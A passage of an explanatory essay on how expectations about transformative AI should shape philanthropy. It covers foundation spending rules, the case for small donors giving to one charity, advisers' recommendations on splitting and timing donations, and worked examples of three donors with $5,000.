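| 20 | 75% | $7.5 billion | $170 million |

By any date, the funder has spent a share of its money equal to the probability that AI has arrived. Under this rule, Manifund's 30–50% by the end of 2029 suits a donor whose median arrival date falls between then and early 2033. MacAskill's 5% would suit a median in the 2070s. High investment returns don't justify his figure when η is 1, because they increase the money available later but make each later dollar less useful. His advice works only if returns to giving diminish more slowly, or if opportunities during the explosion are unusually good.

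The rule leaves out several things. Research takes years to become useful, and other donors may arrive later. Both are reasons to spend more at the start, but the chance to buy AI labour later is a reason to save more.

Coefficient Giving's AI spending, at 5–10% of the relevant capital, is already close to the rate the rule implies. The OpenAI Foundation gives $1 billion a year, but would give nearly $17 billion if it had a ten-year median timeline and applied the rule to its whole stake. AI safety work couldn't use most of that, so the foundation would have to spend heavily on health or other causes, and it would first need to sell shares in a company that hasn't gone public.

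GiveWell would make a smaller change. It would add an explicit adjustment for AI to its estimates of income in the distant future, which would weaken the case for deworming, and it would keep buying bed nets. The Gates Foundation would move some money from its slowest research into trials and delivery.

All of them would hire grantmakers before raising their budgets, because new employees take time to become useful. A funder that wanted to buy AI labour at the decisive moment would also decide in advance what evidence should trigger the purchase and who could approve it. Cotra warns that a process designed for junior staff to propose ordinary grants isn't suited to spending a billion dollars at once.

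## What are individual donors advised to do?

A $5,000 donation is too small to exhaust a cause's good projects. If a cause already receives $1 billion a year and η is 1, another $5,000 lowers the value of the next dollar by 0.0005%. The diminishing returns that lead a foundation to split its budget therefore give a small donor no reason to do the same. If AI safety looks even slightly better than health, the whole $5,000 should go to AI safety.

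*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof. It assumes that the total good, u, changes smoothly with the amounts x₁ to xₙ that a donor gives to n charities. A small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the total is approximately

u(0) + x₁ × ∂u/∂x₁ + … + xₙ × ∂u/∂xₙ

Each slope, such as ∂u/∂x₁, is the good that one more dollar does at the corresponding charity. A donor does the most good by giving everything to the charity with the steepest slope. Splitting the money would do as much good only if the slopes were exactly equal, which almost never happens.

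The argument is a little weaker for tiny organisations. A $5,000 gift to a group with a $200,000 budget lowers the value of its next dollar by about 2.4% if η is 1. That matters only if the donor's second choice is almost as good.

Splitting a donation between two charities sacrifices little if they are about equally effective, but a lot if they aren't. If one does five times as much good per dollar as the other, an even split achieves 60% of what the better charity would achieve alone. In 2009 a reader of GiveWell's blog suggested that donors who insist on supporting both should at least give five times as much to the better one, which achieves 87%. Very small gifts can even leave charities worse off. jefftk (2013), in *Give to multiple charities?*, quotes a former charity worker who remembered a man sending $3 cheques to 75 charities. Each cheque cost more than $3 to process.

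### When can a small donor reasonably split?

The proof depends on a single measure of good, which a donor torn between moral views may not have. Someone who can't compare a year of a child's life with a year of a hen's life can't say which charity does more good per dollar. Such a donor has the same reason to split their giving as Coefficient Giving does, however small the gift.

Personal commitments are another reason to split donations. In *Donation splitting*, Freitas-Groff (2020) accepts the case for giving to one charity, but he gave to two animal groups that year because he sat on the board of one and his fellow donor had a public role with the other. A board member who gives nothing to their own charity may find it harder to persuade others to give.

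Giving What We Can's *Should I split my donation between multiple charities or choose just one?* suggests that giving at least a little to every cause may reduce bias, since people can become attached to the cause they identify with. A donor could get most of this benefit by giving 95% to one cause and dividing the rest among the others. The chance of new evidence is a weaker reason to split, because a donor who changes their mind can give to a different charity next year.

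Giving What We Can also suggests that causes may multiply each other's value, since a long future is worth more if people treat animals well in it. This is a good reason for donors as a group to fund both causes, but not for someone giving $5,000 to split the donation. The slopes in the proof already include any such effect, and one of them is still the steepest.

### What do the advisers recommend?

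Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income each year, and it used to discourage splitting donations more strongly. In *Should you only donate to one charity?* (2013), it advised donors who care about several problems to pick the most pressing one. It also rejected the comparison with a share portfolio, arguing that investors diversify to protect themselves, while the people a charity helps need the charitable sector as a whole to be diversified. A single donor can best contribute to that, it argued, by funding whatever is most neglected.

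Giving What We Can's current advice leaves the choice of cause area to donors. *How do I choose among these charities and funds* advises donors to start with "which cause area(s) best align with your values". For people who can't decide, the *Donation platform* offers an All Causes Bundle.

In *How to choose where to donate*, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours recommends that donors pick the most pressing problems, look for the best organisations "within your top 2–3 problem areas", and break a tie by choosing the organisation furthest from meeting its funding needs. Donors who follow this advice consider several causes but can still give to just one charity.

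80,000 Hours also recommends donor lotteries, in which someone might put in $5,000 for a 5% chance to decide where $100,000 goes. Only the winner has to research where to give, and $100,000 justifies far more research than $5,000. 80,000 Hours suggests a few hours of research for someone giving 1% of their income and perhaps a month for someone giving half.

GiveWell offers donors different funds depending on how much uncertainty they will accept. Its donation page says the Top Charities Fund is for people who want to support the programmes GiveWell is most confident in, while the All Grants Fund includes riskier projects that it expects to do more good overall. On timing, GiveWell wrote after Coefficient Giving's original $175 million commitment that "donating now to our Giving Funds remains an excellent way" to help.

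In its guide to AI risk for philanthropists, Founders Pledge recommends four organisations. It also recommends its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund to donors who want progress on "a range of catastrophic risks - including from advanced AI". The fund suits a donor who worries about catastrophes but doubts that AI will cause the next one.

| Adviser | Dividing between causes | When to give | AI |
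|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | One cause or several, depending on values | A share of income every year | Lists the Transformative AI Fund but hasn't evaluated it |
| GiveWell | Covers only help for people in poor countries | Now | Outside its scope |
| Founders Pledge | Members choose | Now, or much later through its Patient Philanthropy Fund | Recommends AI safety groups and a wider catastrophic risk fund |
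| 80,000 Hours | Compare two or three causes, then pick the best organisation | Now or later, depending on investment returns and other factors | One of its top priorities |

None of the four appears to publish a rule for dividing donations between causes based on AI timelines. Outside the effective altruism movement, the advice on splitting is much the same. Charity Navigator's *Are You Better Off Giving to Multiple Organizations or a Select Few?* urges donors not to divide their budget among many groups.

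Giving What We Can prefers pooled funds for work on catastrophic risks because the field changes quickly and results are hard to measure. It evaluated the old Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and relied on that fund for recommendations. It doesn't think that judgement carries over to the Transformative AI Fund, partly because the new fund has new managers. It will probably evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

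### Giving What We Can's 3.5% discount rate

Giving What We Can uses a 3.5% discount rate to evaluate its own impact. The rate comes from the Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising public spending.

A forum user asked whether that was enough, given the risk of extinction. A Giving What We Can staff member replied that Toby Ord's estimate of that risk works out to only about 0.2% a year. They thought more research would still leave considerable uncertainty, so following the Green Book was a practical choice. Speaking personally, they also said Giving What We Can shouldn't pivot to a single cause such as AI, and that they weren't sure how else transformative AI should affect the organization.

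The 0.2% leaves out the chance that AI makes everyone rich. Suppose someone pledges $5,000 a year for 30 years. At a 3.5% discount rate, the pledge is worth about $92,000 today. If there is also a 6.7% chance each year that transformative AI arrives and makes later gifts useless, it is worth about $44,000. Someone whose median estimate for transformative AI is ten years away should therefore value a new pledge at about half of what the 3.5% rate implies, and care more about what the donor gives in the first few years. This doesn't mean Giving What We Can should drop its other causes, since malaria nets bought in those years would still save lives.

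### Should a small donor give sooner?

The argument that small donors should concentrate on one cause also applies to years. A gift of $5,000 won't use up the good opportunities in 2027, so a donor who knew which year was best would give everything in that year. Spreading gifts over several years makes sense mainly for people who expect to learn something useful in the meantime, or who don't want to rely on one guess about the best year.

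*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, by a former tech worker with a large donor-advised fund, proposes a giving schedule for people in that position. The donor wants to give equal amounts each year until AI makes the money irrelevant. If that happens in five years, the donor should give 20% of the starting balance a year, and if it happens in ten, 10%. Someone who thinks both are equally likely assigns half the money to each plan, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. For a median of seven years with a wider spread of dates, the first year's donation in the model is about 20%.

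A large funder with η = 1 would give slightly less at the start in the two-date example, about 13.3% a year and then 6.7%, because there is a 50% chance that gifts in the last five years will still matter. Neither schedule accounts for investment returns. One commenter expected AI-focused hedge funds to earn 50–100% a year, which would be a strong reason to wait. The fund's owner, who assumes about 5% after inflation, replied that other investors have also seen those funds' past results, so prices should already reflect them. Small donors mostly can't invest in such funds.

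One household has already increased its giving in response to short AI timelines. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, jefftk (2026) reports that his family had given half of its income for years, then gave 81% ($142,488) in 2025 and withdrew $72,000 of savings to do it. He argues that savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly, and that the family won't need them if it goes very well. Savings would improve the family's life only if the world stayed fairly normal, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely.

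Jefftk's reasoning is harder to act on for people with less money. He says his family could pay off its house and still have about $1 million. In a reply to ScienceMon's case for giving sooner, another forum user described a future in which AI takes most jobs, capital becomes much more valuable and billions of people need help. Savings would then be worth a lot to the donor and anyone the donor wanted to help. Someone whose job AI might take should keep enough to live on before copying jefftk.

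### Where should other donors give after the $1 billion?

Coefficient Giving's surge in funding for GiveWell matters to GiveWell's other donors. Since GiveWell lowered its funding bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, an extra $5,000 does about 25% less good than before. Donors can't avoid this by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation instead. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, puts the foundation's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at roughly 16 times the benchmark, but explains that gifts to top charities free GiveWell's other money for grants that average about 6 times the benchmark.

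GiveWell's estimate of $4,100 per death prevented with those nets is therefore misleading for donors deciding where to give. If a grant at 6 times the benchmark produced the same mix of benefits, preventing a death would cost about $10,900, and $5,000 would prevent about half a death.

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, thinks most people should keep giving to GiveWell. He thinks people who give millions have more reason to consider other options, such as education, violence against women, mental health and early-stage charities. He runs a fund for growing health charities and warns readers to allow for his conflict of interest.

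Someone from the same fund went further, suggesting in a forum discussion that all of GiveWell's other donors could support smaller organisations this year and return to GiveWell later if it needed them. The head of a charity that GiveWell funds worried that large grants would favour big international organisations, which can spend money quickly, and leave too little for small groups with new ideas. He proposed reserving some money for those groups, even though this would take more of a funder's time per dollar.

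A GiveWell employee, also speaking personally, disputed that Coefficient Giving had already covered GiveWell's needs. Many people had assumed that GiveWell could use only $500–600 million in 2026, but it roughly doubled its plans once it expected more money. The reply was that GiveWell had granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023, so donors could reasonably wait to see whether it spends the new money. The employee prefers riskier projects, so they don't donate to GiveWell themselves and give about a fifth of their donations to an organisation that starts new charities.

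Coefficient Giving calls some movement of money away from GiveWell "perfectly rational" but thinks donors shouldn't overreact. It argues that other donors should also give now, rather than wait a year, to help charities grow. It sees no new reason to prefer GiveWell to its own work in global health and wellbeing, or the reverse, because it is trying to equalise the two funding bars. In its July announcement, GiveWell promised to tell donors if it comes to think they have better options.

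AI timelines affect this choice because charities spend donations at different times. Lewars distinguishes money that GiveWell hasn't committed, money it has promised for later years, and money already in use. A donor whose median estimate for transformative AI is 2060 has little reason to care which group their gift falls into, but one who expects it in 2030 should prefer a charity that will spend the money next year, even if that charity is slightly less cost-effective.

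### Three donors with $5,000

| Donor | Median for transformative AI | Other beliefs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 2032 | The next $1 billion of AI safety work lowers extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points | All to AI safety, now |
| Nurse | 2032 | The next $1 billion lowers it by 0.001 points | All to fast health programmes, now |
| Teacher | 2060 | 60% confident in a view that favours helping people, 40% in one that favours animals, with no common unit | $3,000 to health and $2,000 to animals |

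The engineer and the nurse both value a year of life equally, whoever lives it, ignore future generations, and think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. As before, extinction would destroy 320 billion years of life. On the engineer's estimate, $1 billion of safety work saves an average of 32 million years of life, so $5,000 saves 160 years. Spent on health at $100 per year of healthy life, the same $5,000 saves 50 years, or about 45 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, so the engineer should choose AI safety.

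On the nurse's estimate, the same safety work saves only 16 years per $5,000, so health programmes are a better use of her money. Within health, her short timelines mean she should favour nets or vaccines over deworming, and a charity that will spend the money soon.

The engineer could give through the Transformative AI Fund or directly to a small group he knows well. aaboyles doubts that AI safety has room for gifts from people who aren't wealthy, but sixteen gifts of $5,000 would pay for one of the fund's $80,000 grants. He could also wait for Giving What We Can's evaluation, which would delay his gift by only a few months.

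The teacher splits the money because of her moral beliefs, and her timelines don't affect the proportions. If she decided that good could be measured in the same unit under both moral views after all, she should give the whole $5,000 to whichever cause did more good by that measure. Her median date for transformative AI is 2060, so slow programmes such as deworming keep most of their value and she can consider them alongside bed nets.

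If the teacher's median moved to 2032, she could keep the $3,000 and $2,000 amounts but change the charities. The health money would go to programmes that work faster, and some of the animal money might go to persuading AI developers to consider animals' interests. One forum writer argues for that work by supposing an 80% chance that AI aligned with human wishes would be good for animals. The remaining 20% is still a large risk, and the work receives much less than a fifth as much money as AI safety, so the next dollar might do more good there than in AI safety. This argument assumes that returns fall in proportion to funding and that the two problems are equally hard to solve. The teacher would have to judge the second assumption for herself.
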